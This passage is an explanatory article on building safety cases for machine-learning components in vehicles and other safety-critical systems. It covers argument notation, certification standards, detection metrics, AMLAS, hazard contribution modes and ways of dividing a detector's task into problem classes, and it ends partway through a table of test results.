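# Safety cases for machine-learning components: dividing a function into problem classes with subgoals and metrics

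## What a safety case is and why learned components strain it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). International rules for approving automated vehicles now require a safety argument too, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026). The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The author of a safety case for an automated car can therefore admit that accidents will happen, but must show that the remaining risk is low enough for society to accept.

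In a safety case, a claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as that a car's camera software finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results or review records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Loba and colleagues describe an older habit among car makers of skipping that reasoning and only collecting the documents that the standards require, which they consider inadequate for automated driving. Context is the set of conditions under which a claim holds, such as the roads and weather the system will meet. An assumption is something the author takes as true without proving it in the safety case. If the context changes, the argument may no longer hold, even if every test result stays the same.

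### A small argument tree

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language in which claims appear as "goals" and evidence as "solutions". "Strategies" between them show how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Boxes at the side contain context, assumptions and justifications.

In the tree that Paterson and colleagues give for a learned component, the top goal is that the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment. Four context boxes beside the goal contain descriptions of the operating environment, the system and its architecture, and the component, along with the list of allocated requirements. A single assumption is attached, that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly. The strategy below the goal is to argue separately over development and deployment. These two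 branches continue through further subgoals until each ends in a solution, such as a test report.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. If the people who analysed the vehicle's hazards missed one, everything below the top goal could be true and the vehicle could still be dangerous. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, accept this and put the support for the assumption in the safety case for the whole system.

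Loba and colleagues favour developing a safety case alongside the system, through preliminary, interim and operational versions, over writing it after the design work has finished. Engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have, a bias that Loba and colleagues link to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

### System, component, model

The system, the machine-learning (ML) component and the trained model need separate names because they are easy to confuse. In the example of a car that must obey stop signs, the system is the car. A camera supplies frames, software cleans them up, and an object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and labels it. A database then tracks the objects from frame to frame, and a decision component applies the brakes. The detector is the ML component, which means the part whose behaviour comes from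 training data, together with its interfaces to everything around it. It contains the trained model, a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical weights. Hawkins and colleagues define the component as the model plus the hardware and software it runs on.

An error in the model does not always create a hazard on the road. The car's camera captures the same sign in many successive frames, so a model that misses the sign in one frame in twenty will not necessarily cause the car to miss one sign in twenty. Other equipment, such as a map, may also reduce what the component has to achieve alone. However, a model that passes its tests on a development computer may perform worse in the car, because the lighter software library there stores the weights at lower precision.

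### How engineers argue for ordinary software

For conventional software, the safety argument rests on a chain from requirements to code that people can read. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements, and then into source code. They keep links between these steps so that an assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement that explains it, or a requirement to its code.

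Tests then have to cover both the requirements and the code. Requirements coverage means that every requirement has tests. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise, and DO-178C uses three grades of it: whether every statement ran, whether every decision came out both true and false, and whether each condition within a decision independently affected the outcome. When requirements-based tests never reach a line of code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

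*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies three places where a neural network breaks this scheme. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) applies the analysis to railways, where the software standard EN 50716 sets similar coverage requirements.

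The traceability issue arises because a training algorithm sets the weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "recognise a partly hidden stop sign". The rest of the argument depends on links between detailed requirements and implementation, and those links do not exist.

Learned components cause problems for both requirements coverage and structural coverage. If the trained model itself stands in for the detailed requirements, nobody can list those requirements or show that tests cover them. Structural coverage is too easy to achieve, because a neural network runs as a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic with almost no branches, and its behaviour depends on the numbers that pass through. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. A developer could therefore satisfy the structural coverage objective with a single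 input and learn nothing about how the network handles others.

Verification is difficult because standards expect people to review detailed requirements for accuracy and consistency, and people cannot review a weight matrix that way. Testing the model on data sets can help achieve some of the review's aims, and Thomas and Conrad conclude that developers can still partly meet the verification objectives.

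Dmitriev and colleagues found a route to certification under the existing rules. Developers train the network as part of system engineering and hand the finished model to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. The route works at Level D, one step above "no safety effect", because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at that level, so a developer can meet every objective that applies. All three issues remain for a function whose failure could kill someone.

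The more general difficulty underlying them is that a learned component's specification is always incomplete. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify what the component should do, and nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover, and it may not. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In ordinary code, a reviewer could find a rule like that and delete it.

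Thomas and Conrad propose to solve some of these problems by dividing the operating environment into small sets of conditions, each with its own requirements and tests. This restores an intermediate level of requirements between "detect obstacles" and the model's weights. They see no comparable solution for structural coverage, and they expect a learned component on its own to reach only the lower levels of safety integrity. They therefore expect most critical uses to also need conventional checks or a second, dissimilar component alongside it.

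### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bear on a learned component in a car, and all three are under revision.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning broken hardware or software that departs from its specification. Its software volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), covers development from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to testing of the embedded software. It expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well the function works when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is still the published one, but a draft of the next is well advanced. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

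ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, applies when a detector runs exactly as built but still misses a sign in fog. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what the function can do or in how its developers specified it, and gives guidance on design, testing and operation to keep the resulting risk reasonable. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The 2022 edition is in force, and work on a draft of the second edition began in July 2026.

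ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the other two standards for learned elements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a traffic-sign detector to show what the standard requires in practice. Developers must trace each refined AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. They must check their data sets for gaps that could lead to a violation, and set pass and fail criteria for every test of the component. If the component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, they must report that to the team responsible for the surrounding system.

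The document calls for each project to construct its own assurance argument. It does not prescribe how to reach an acceptable result because, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for such detailed requirements. It does not cover hazard analysis. ISO already lists the specification for revision and is turning it into a series. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements.

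### Counting right and wrong detections

Most evidence about a detector begins with counts. Suppose a test contains 1,000 camera frames, 200 of which show a stop sign, and checks only whether the detector reports a stop sign in each frame.

| | Detector reports a sign | Detector reports no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present (200 frames) | 190 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No sign present (800 frames) | 6 false positives | 794 true negatives |

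A false negative is a real object that the component misses, and a false positive is a reported object that is not there. Recall is the share of real objects that the component detects:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 190/200 = 95%

Precision is the share of reports that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 190/196 ≈ 97%

Recall depends only on the top row of the table, but precision depends on both rows, so it changes with how common signs are. If only 20 of 1,000 frames contained a sign, the detector, with the same error rates, would find 19 of them and raise about seven false alarms among the other 980 frames. Its precision would drop to roughly 73%.

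A detector also has to put the object in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area that the predicted box and the correct box share by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. Testers choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which a box counts as a true positive. With a threshold of 0.7, this box would instead count as a false positive and the object as a miss. Any reported recall for an object detector therefore depends on an IoU threshold, whether or not the report includes it.

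Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall into one score. It summarises how precision changes as the detector's confidence threshold is lowered to raise recall, and averages the result over object types.

### AMLAS and what it leaves open

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers an ML component. The engineer fills in a GSN pattern, a ready-made tree with blanks for the project's details, at the end of each of its six stages. The completed trees together form the component's safety case. The team often has to return to an earlier stage because of results from a later one. Paterson and colleagues work through the method using a stop-sign detector as an example.

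The first stage, scoping, defines what the vehicle needs from the component without mentioning machine learning. The example starts from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and derives three requirements, given how many signs the car will pass, how many frames it will see of each, and its braking distance. The detector shall find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres. It shall report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames. It shall place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Considering detection alone, the counts in the table above would just meet the first requirement and meet the second by a small margin.

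In the second stage, the engineer translates these into performance and robustness requirements on the model. Here the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and the robustness requirement is that this score holds across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In Hawkins's version of the example, the team has about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain, so it has to remove signs not used in Britain. The team also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

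In the fourth stage, model learning, the team trains many candidate models, picks one that balances misses against false alarms, and records the reasons. In the fifth, verification, people who took no part in development test the chosen model on data that deliberately over-represent hard cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The sixth stage, deployment, includes repeating the tests on the car's own hardware and setting up monitoring in case conditions on the road drift from what the developers assumed.

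Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts, so the process is usable. It is less certain whether it yields sound safety cases, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating that. The harder problem for users is deriving the specific requirements. AMLAS takes the system safety requirements, including acceptable risk targets, as input from domain experts or regulators. The stop-sign example lists the factors behind the 95% and the 80 metres but doesn't show the calculation. The move to an mAP of 0.90 needs its own justification, because one combined score has to guarantee three separate requirements, and a gain in precision could hide a loss in recall. Paterson and colleagues list defining precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

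A second example shows how much of a requirement can be lost when it is translated for a model. Hawkins and colleagues begin with a requirement that a detector identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. They translate this into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. The rule is precise and testable, but it constrains only the boxes that the detector draws, so a detector that drew none would comply. Missing a pedestrian and misplacing one are different failures that need separate requirements.

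To close that gap, the engineer first analyses what the component is for and which of its errors could contribute to harm. The engineer then divides the task into problem classes, parts that can each fail in their own way, whether because of an operating condition such as fog or a weakness typical of learned systems. Each class receives a subgoal, a claim about that class that helps to support the claim about the whole component. The metrics and the values they must reach should be chosen only after the subgoals are set, because a metric is useful only if it is relevant to its subgoal. The team then gathers enough evidence for each class and assembles the argument that joins the classes together.

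## Analysing the function: from system hazards to the component's errors

An error in a pedestrian detector can harm people only if it makes the car brake too late or brake hard for no reason. The engineer therefore starts with the hazards of the whole system, identifies which outputs of the ML component could contribute to each one, and leaves out errors that cannot lead to harm.

### From the hazard to a list of errors

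*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole chain from system hazards to the component's errors for an underwater robot that inspects offshore equipment such as pipelines. A neural network recognises objects in the robot's camera images, and other software uses the results to plan a path and avoid obstacles.

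The analysis begins with what the people who depend on the mission want. The robot should inspect every item on its list, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from the equipment and dock safely. Any breach of these conditions is a system-level event to prevent.

The next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", to each flow of data between parts of the system. For the flow from object detection to path planning, misclassification can cause a "wrong value", which can lead to erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections. The team also notes remedies, such as keeping the largest safe distance whenever the classifier is uncertain. A remedy can introduce a new condition to protect, so the team repeats the study.

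The engineers then write the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and combine the chains into a fault tree. The tree has an unwanted event, such as losing the safe distance, at the top and component errors at the bottom. An "and" gate between levels means several faults must occur together, and an "or" gate means one is enough. The engineers can also use the tree to derive a tolerable error rate for the component from a tolerable accident rate.

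Only some misclassifications belong on the list. For a component that reads traffic lights, Dong and colleagues treat mistaking red for green as safety-critical and mistaking green for red as a performance issue. The second judgement depends on how the vehicle responds, because a car that brakes sharply at a green light could be hit from behind.

The last step is to define each error precisely enough to count it. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argues that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose. The engineer has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and with how much of the person hidden the component must detect one, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

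Developers of automated cars cannot assume that this work has already been done. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, presupposes that developers have broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that they have not done so for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and a person takes over on request. An earlier safety rating does not replace this work either, because a component can contribute to a hazard through its functional insufficiencies even if the analysis of malfunctions gave it no safety rating (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026).

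### Hazard contribution modes

A search for component failures will miss some contributions to system hazards, because an output can meet its requirement and still endanger the system. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore classify hazard contribution modes, the ways a learned component's output can lead to a hazardous system state.

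They compare the output with three limits: the error within which an output still counts as accurate, the error that the requirement allows, and the error at which the system becomes unsafe. The safety limit can be narrower than either of the others. Suppose a lane detector counts as accurate to within 5 centimetres and its requirement allows 20, but on a narrow bridge the car can tolerate only 10. An output that is 15 centimetres off then meets the requirement but is unsafe. If the car could tolerate only 3 centimetres, even some outputs that count as accurate would be unsafe.

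Smith and colleagues distinguish four modes by asking whether the hazardous output is accurate and whether the developers expected that kind of behaviour, given their requirements and validation tests.

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A lane-keeping component correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but it is an old marking that no longer applies. | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane. |
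| Unexpected performance | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a head-on collision, a move its training rewarded, while the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. | A detector with good average test results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. |

The failure modes in which the component measures accurately are the most useful addition, because ordinary test scores would not reveal them. A lane detector can locate every marking in its test set and still follow the wrong one through roadworks. The developers have to change what the component should find and then include old and temporary markings in its data, because measuring more accurately would not prevent this error.

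The distinction between expected and unexpected performance is harder to apply. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ little conceptually and have overlapping causes. The old lane marking counts as expected because a hazard analysis can identify roadworks in advance, even if the training data omit them. A team whose hazard analysis had overlooked roadworks could reasonably put the same event in the bottom row. The distinction is more helpful for choosing countermeasures. Developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training objectives and tests, but for the unexpected ones they rely more on monitoring and backup mechanisms while the system runs.

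Each mode then becomes a branch of the safety case. For expected and accurate outputs, Smith and colleagues provide a GSN pattern with two lines of argument. The first is that each output is either harmless when accurate, or the system masks it once it crosses the safety limit. This assumes that the system can detect the crossing. The second is that the developers have dealt with each known cause of the mode.

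Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide for thinking about hazards and do not claim the list of causes is complete. They also leave out interactions between components. This is a significant gap for a car where a tracker or a map can hide a detector's error or make it worse.

### The road-surface case

The analysis can greatly simplify the rest of the safety case when only one kind of error is dangerous. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, describe an example from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the car maker Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a learned classifier decides whether the road is dry, meaning that nothing lies between the tyre and the road surface. The chassis and powertrain controls use its output to adapt to the available grip.

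In earlier versions, the controls limited the classifier's influence on the car, so the hazard analysis required only ordinary quality management for it. The developers then considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. The classifier still had to tell whether the road was dry, but a wrong answer could now do more damage. It received a safety requirement that it shall not report "dry" when the road is not dry. The requirement carries ASIL B, the second lowest of the four automotive safety integrity levels in ISO 26262.

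The classifier can make two errors. If it reports "not dry" on a dry road, the car drives more cautiously than it needs to, which violates no safety goal. If it reports "dry" on a wet road, the controls may rely on grip that isn't there, so only this error matters for the safety requirement.

Burton and colleagues treat "dry" as the positive answer, so their dangerous error, wrongly answering "dry", is a false positive, whereas a missed stop sign is a false negative. A low false-negative rate is therefore reassuring only if the reader knows which answer counts as positive.

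The developers designed the system around this asymmetry. It combines samples from several sensors over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it reports "not dry" when predictions conflict. If a sound is ambiguous, it can mark its output as invalid, which also leads to cautious control. These measures reduce dangerous errors but increase harmless ones. The system can accept only so many harmless errors, because a classifier that always answered "not dry" would be safe but useless.

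#### Why a simple learning method helped

The classifier uses adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation, which is much simpler than a deep neural network. Training produces a typical sound profile, or prototype, for each of the two classes and pushes the prototypes as far apart as possible. The developers set a maximum distance from the "dry" prototype. When the car is running, a polynomial adjusts that prototype to the current situation. The classifier then measures how far the new sound is from the adjusted prototype. It outputs "dry" if the sound is within the maximum distance and "not dry" otherwise.

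This helped the argument in two ways. The prototypes have the same form as the processed audio signals, so engineers could check them against what experts know about the sound of dry and wet roads. The distance also changes gradually with the input, so a slightly more worn tyre cannot cause a sudden jump in the output, as a small change to a neural network's input sometimes can. The engineers could therefore study the effect of factors such as tread depth more easily and needed far fewer field tests.

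Burton and colleagues included the method's weaknesses in the safety case as well as its strengths. With only one prototype for dry roads, the method generalised poorly to completely new types of surface. In some situations the polynomial moved the "dry" prototype towards the region for wet roads, which made wrong classifications more likely. The distance was also an incomplete measure of an answer's uncertainty. The team proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a check for unfamiliar inputs.

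Burton and colleagues call the safety case convincing, but they recommend that an independent party examine it. They leave open how finely to divide the operating conditions and what statistical performance the classifier must demonstrate. Their example was unusually favourable because the car could always fall back on "not dry". A pedestrian detector has no answer that is safe in every situation, since braking for every doubtful shape would endanger people in the cars behind.

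### Dividing by subtask

The road-surface classifier gives one of two answers, but an object detector does several jobs at once and can fail at one while succeeding at the others. Dong and colleagues divide detection into four subtasks. They start from the "birth" of an object, the moment it appears large enough in the camera's view, for example by covering a minimum number of pixels.

- Classification: the component gives the object the right label.
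- Localisation: it puts the object in the right place, which developers usually measure by IoU.
- Detection timing: it reports the object soon enough, for example within a set number of frames after its birth.
- Tracking: it follows the object reliably enough for the parts of the system that make decisions.

Each type of failure affects the vehicle differently. If the component recognises a pedestrian but places them a metre too far to the left, the car may plan a path through the pedestrian's actual position. If it labels and locates the pedestrian correctly but too late, the car cannot brake in time.

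Dong and colleagues develop the argument fully only for classification. Their measure is the probability that the component misclassifies the next random input it meets in operation. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs the component would get wrong, so an error on a common input counts for more than an error on a rare one. The subgoal is that, at a stated level of confidence, this probability stays below a required bound that comes from the fault tree.

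The subgoal covers only misclassifications that matter for safety. An "input" here means the frame in which an object first appears, because the statistics assume independent inputs and successive frames of the same object are nearly identical.

For localisation, timing and tracking, Dong and colleagues suggest using the same approach with a suitable measure for each, but leave this to future work. Tracking is likely to be the hardest because it involves the same object over many frames, so engineers cannot get independent inputs by taking one frame per object. They would probably have to treat each track as one input, which would leave them far fewer inputs to count.

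Some errors could fit more than one of the four subtasks. If the detector never reports a particular pedestrian, the engineer could call this a wrong classification (as background) or an unlimited delay. Either works, as long as one of the subgoals clearly includes it. The engineer should also compare the subtasks with the outputs that the rest of the system uses. If the path planner uses each pedestrian's speed, for example, the tracking subgoal has to cover errors in speed as well as lost tracks.

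### Dividing by error class

Burton divides the task by type of wrong output, then asks what could produce each type. In his causal model, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, such as poor performance on unfamiliar pedestrians. When a triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, the model makes an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not catch or compensate for it.

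The model adapts an older account of how faults lead to failures in computer systems. Under this model, developers can intervene by removing causes during design or by stopping errors from becoming failures during operation.

Burton applies it to a pedestrian detector for automated driving. The detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with a true positive rate and position accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. The project has to set numerical values for the range, N and the other quantities. The table below summarises his excerpt from the analysis, with metrics in brackets.

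| Error class | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification and limited oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD model) | None listed |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling (remaining error and accuracy rates) | None listed |
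| False negatives | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor input changes | Adversarial training (robustness to altered inputs) | Robustness certificates (size of change they cover) |
| False negatives | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification and limited oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD model) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
| False positives | Reliance on irrelevant cues | Spurious correlations in the training data | Choice of training set (conceptual disentanglement) | Plausibility checks (diagnostic coverage) |
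| False positives | Lack of generalisation | Shift between training and operating data | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (diagnostic coverage) |

Temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence scores so that, for example, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Adversarial training uses deliberately altered inputs to make the model less sensitive to small input changes, and a robustness certificate guarantees that no input change up to a certain size will alter the answer. Conceptual disentanglement is how well the model separates different concepts internally. Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors in a class that a measure catches during operation.

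As an example of how the fourth row could work, suppose nobody specified that "pedestrian" includes people in wheelchairs, and the training images contain very few of them. The model does not learn to recognise wheelchair users and misses one crossing the road. During design, the developers can balance the training set and measure how much of their description of the operating domain it covers. During operation, the car can compare the camera's results with radar, which may show an object where the model found none. Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of such misses that the comparison catches.

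Separating the error classes matters because some errors are easier to catch than others. A plausibility check can often remove a false positive, such as a "pedestrian" that appears for a single frame, but a missed object is harder to notice. Suppose a model produces 20 false positives and 20 false negatives in a test. If later checks catch 90% of the false positives and half of the false negatives, 2 false alarms and 10 missed pedestrians remain. The developers might then retrain the model to miss fewer people, even if it raises more false alarms. Burton recommends weighing the classes against each other in this way, and notes that scores combining precision and recall are of limited use for this comparison.

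The classes come together in a single inference. For each class *k*, let E be the result of testing the model and VT the value it has to reach. Let OT be the share of errors that the operation-time measures catch and DC the share they need to catch. The argument then has the form:

if E*ₖ* ≥ VT*ₖ* and OT*ₖ* ≥ DC*ₖ* for every class *k*, then infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC

Here λ is the rate at which the ML system breaks its safety requirements, and AC is the lowest acceptable rate of meeting them. Inferring the system's real performance from the evidence takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith", because the evidence does not prove it. The evidence should be chosen to make this leap as small as possible.

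Some entries in the table leave a large gap between the property measured and the model's failures. For example, coverage of the operating domain shows that the training set includes many conditions, but not that the model misses fewer pedestrians in them. Burton requires developers to argue that each property they measure correlates with the failures that remain. His table is a useful starting point for that argument but does not supply it.

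The error classes also share causes. Lack of generalisation appears under all three, so a team that investigates each class separately could repeat work or assume that someone else is handling the shared cause. Some safety cases therefore use such weaknesses, known as AI safety concerns, as the problem classes. Others divide the task by operating conditions such as weather and light.

### End-to-end driving models

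All these divisions are easier when the component has a limited job, such as finding pedestrians. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. It may never produce a list of pedestrians, even internally, in which case an engineer cannot count missed pedestrians or measure how well the model localises them.

One older response was to avoid such models. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, recommend splitting large networks into modules with clear interfaces, for example one that describes the surroundings and another that plans the path. Smaller modules are easier to verify. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still supports this advice, noting that fixed interfaces let developers secure and update one part of the software without securing the whole system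 again, as long as the part meets its specification.

Schwalbe and Schels also propose a way to split a network after training. Engineers look for places where its internal signals correspond to concepts that people understand, such as a foot or a head. They remove weak connections, identify the parts that produce and use these concepts, and split the network there. They then test the pieces, retrain them if necessary and assess the safety of each one.

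Schwalbe and Schels tested only the search for concepts, not the splitting of a network. They used a small network that recognised 15 types of German traffic sign and classified 98.2% of signs correctly. They looked for the digits on speed limit signs in its internal signals. For the digit 3, their best method reached an average overlap of 0.47 with the correct area, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network evidently contained usable information about the digit, but the method located it only roughly. Digits on a sign are also very different from the concepts in a driving model.

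#### Safety case patterns for vision-language-action models

Newer driving models make the older advice harder to follow. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument by what the vehicle does with an instruction, rather than trying to split the model.

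The RAISE method has two GSN patterns, one for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern breaks its claim down by driving scenario. An instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park and deadly with a pedestrian behind the car, so the engineer has to decide which instructions are dangerous in each scenario.

To do this, Yu and colleagues extend hazard analysis and risk assessment, the standard automotive method for rating the risk of each combination of malfunction and driving situation. The standard method covers only hazardous events, so they add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the vehicle follows a safe instruction. The engineer then fills in the patterns with the results, breaks the goals down further where necessary, and searches the system's documentation for evidence for each of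 the lowest-level goals.

They demonstrate RAISE on SimLingo, a VLA model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. The analysis lists five system functions:

- processing the camera's information properly
- reaching the destination
- commenting on the current driving situation
- aligning the action space
- rejecting dangerous instructions

It also lists nine scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

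This gives the safety case clear problem classes without requiring knowledge of the model's internal structure. It also covers a hazard that a division into perception subtasks would miss, since a car could perceive everything correctly and still follow a dangerous instruction. But the hard part of perception remains in a single function, "process information properly". According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), VLA driving models may detect objects that don't exist or miss pedestrians. These errors are false positives and false negatives, and the two instruction patterns don't divide them further.

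The nine scenarios overlap too, because a car can slow down at an intersection while changing lanes. A safety case would need rules for such combinations. Yu and colleagues present their work as an initial approach, and their case study uses only simulation. They plan to extend the patterns to ambiguous or malicious instructions and to conflicts between different kinds of sensor input.

#### Other ways to divide the argument

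Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, divide the safety case for an end-to-end system by development process. One of them works at Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving software. The process has three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. These contain 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. The argument makes 90 claims by covering six factors for each stage: people, tools, methods, materials such as data sets, the organisational environment, and measurement.

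This structure can reveal that nobody checked the testers' qualifications or the quality of a data set, but it does not identify the driving errors that could hurt someone. For that, the framework relies on a supporting claim that the vehicle's requirements are complete and correct. To justify this claim, the developers still have to work from hazards to errors.

Developers can also train the model end to end but have it produce some readable intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned signals that people cannot read, alongside explicit objects and road elements that the company uses for safety checks. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate onboard system monitors every path the driving model proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns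 of the risks in competitors' single end-to-end systems, though Waymo has a commercial interest in this comparison.

An independent survey supports the general idea of monitoring. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end models still consists mainly of benchmark results, and that practical systems will probably need mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car drives.

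With such a monitor, engineers can define error classes for the proposed path, such as passing too close to a person, leaving the road or braking without reason. Hazard contribution modes also apply at this level, as in the example of the aircraft banking the wrong way. But the monitor can reject a path through a pedestrian only if it detects the pedestrian. Waymo's monitor is itself an AI system, so its developers would have to analyse its missed objects, position errors and delays as they would for any other detector. They would also have to show that it does not tend to miss the same people as the model it checks.

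## Dividing the task by operating condition

After identifying which errors are dangerous, the engineer finds out under which conditions they occur. A detector may miss far more people on a rainy night than on a dry day, so engineers often subdivide each kind of error by weather, light, road layout and similar conditions. Together these make up the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions the developers designed the system for.

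### Why one average can mislead

If the conditions do not overlap and together cover everything the component will meet, its overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

P(fail) = Σ P(*c*) · P(fail | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of cases in which condition *c* holds, and P(fail | *c*) is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 20% on rainy nights, and that 90% of pedestrians appear in dry daylight and 10% on rainy nights. It misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% overall. In a town where 30% of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, the same detector would miss 6.7%. If rainy-night pedestrians made up only 2% of the test set, the measured miss rate would be 1.4%. None of these averages shows that the detector is twenty times as likely to miss a pedestrian on a rainy night as in dry daylight.

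In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use this sum in a safety case template that connects a perception component's test results to the vehicle's crash risk. For each hazardous driving situation, they multiply three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that the component then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that the sequence ends in a crash. They break down the second probability by "perception-only" conditions, such as lighting or an object's colour, which make errors more likely but do not constrain how the car drives. Cases outside the listed conditions go into a "nominal" class.

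Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped car in a small city. The moving car has a learned detector that processes laser-scanner (lidar) data. Its tracker loses an object after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and in the worst case a further five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. A dangerous sequence therefore contains at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames in the approach. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, so they made these a separate class.

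| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on share of cases | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
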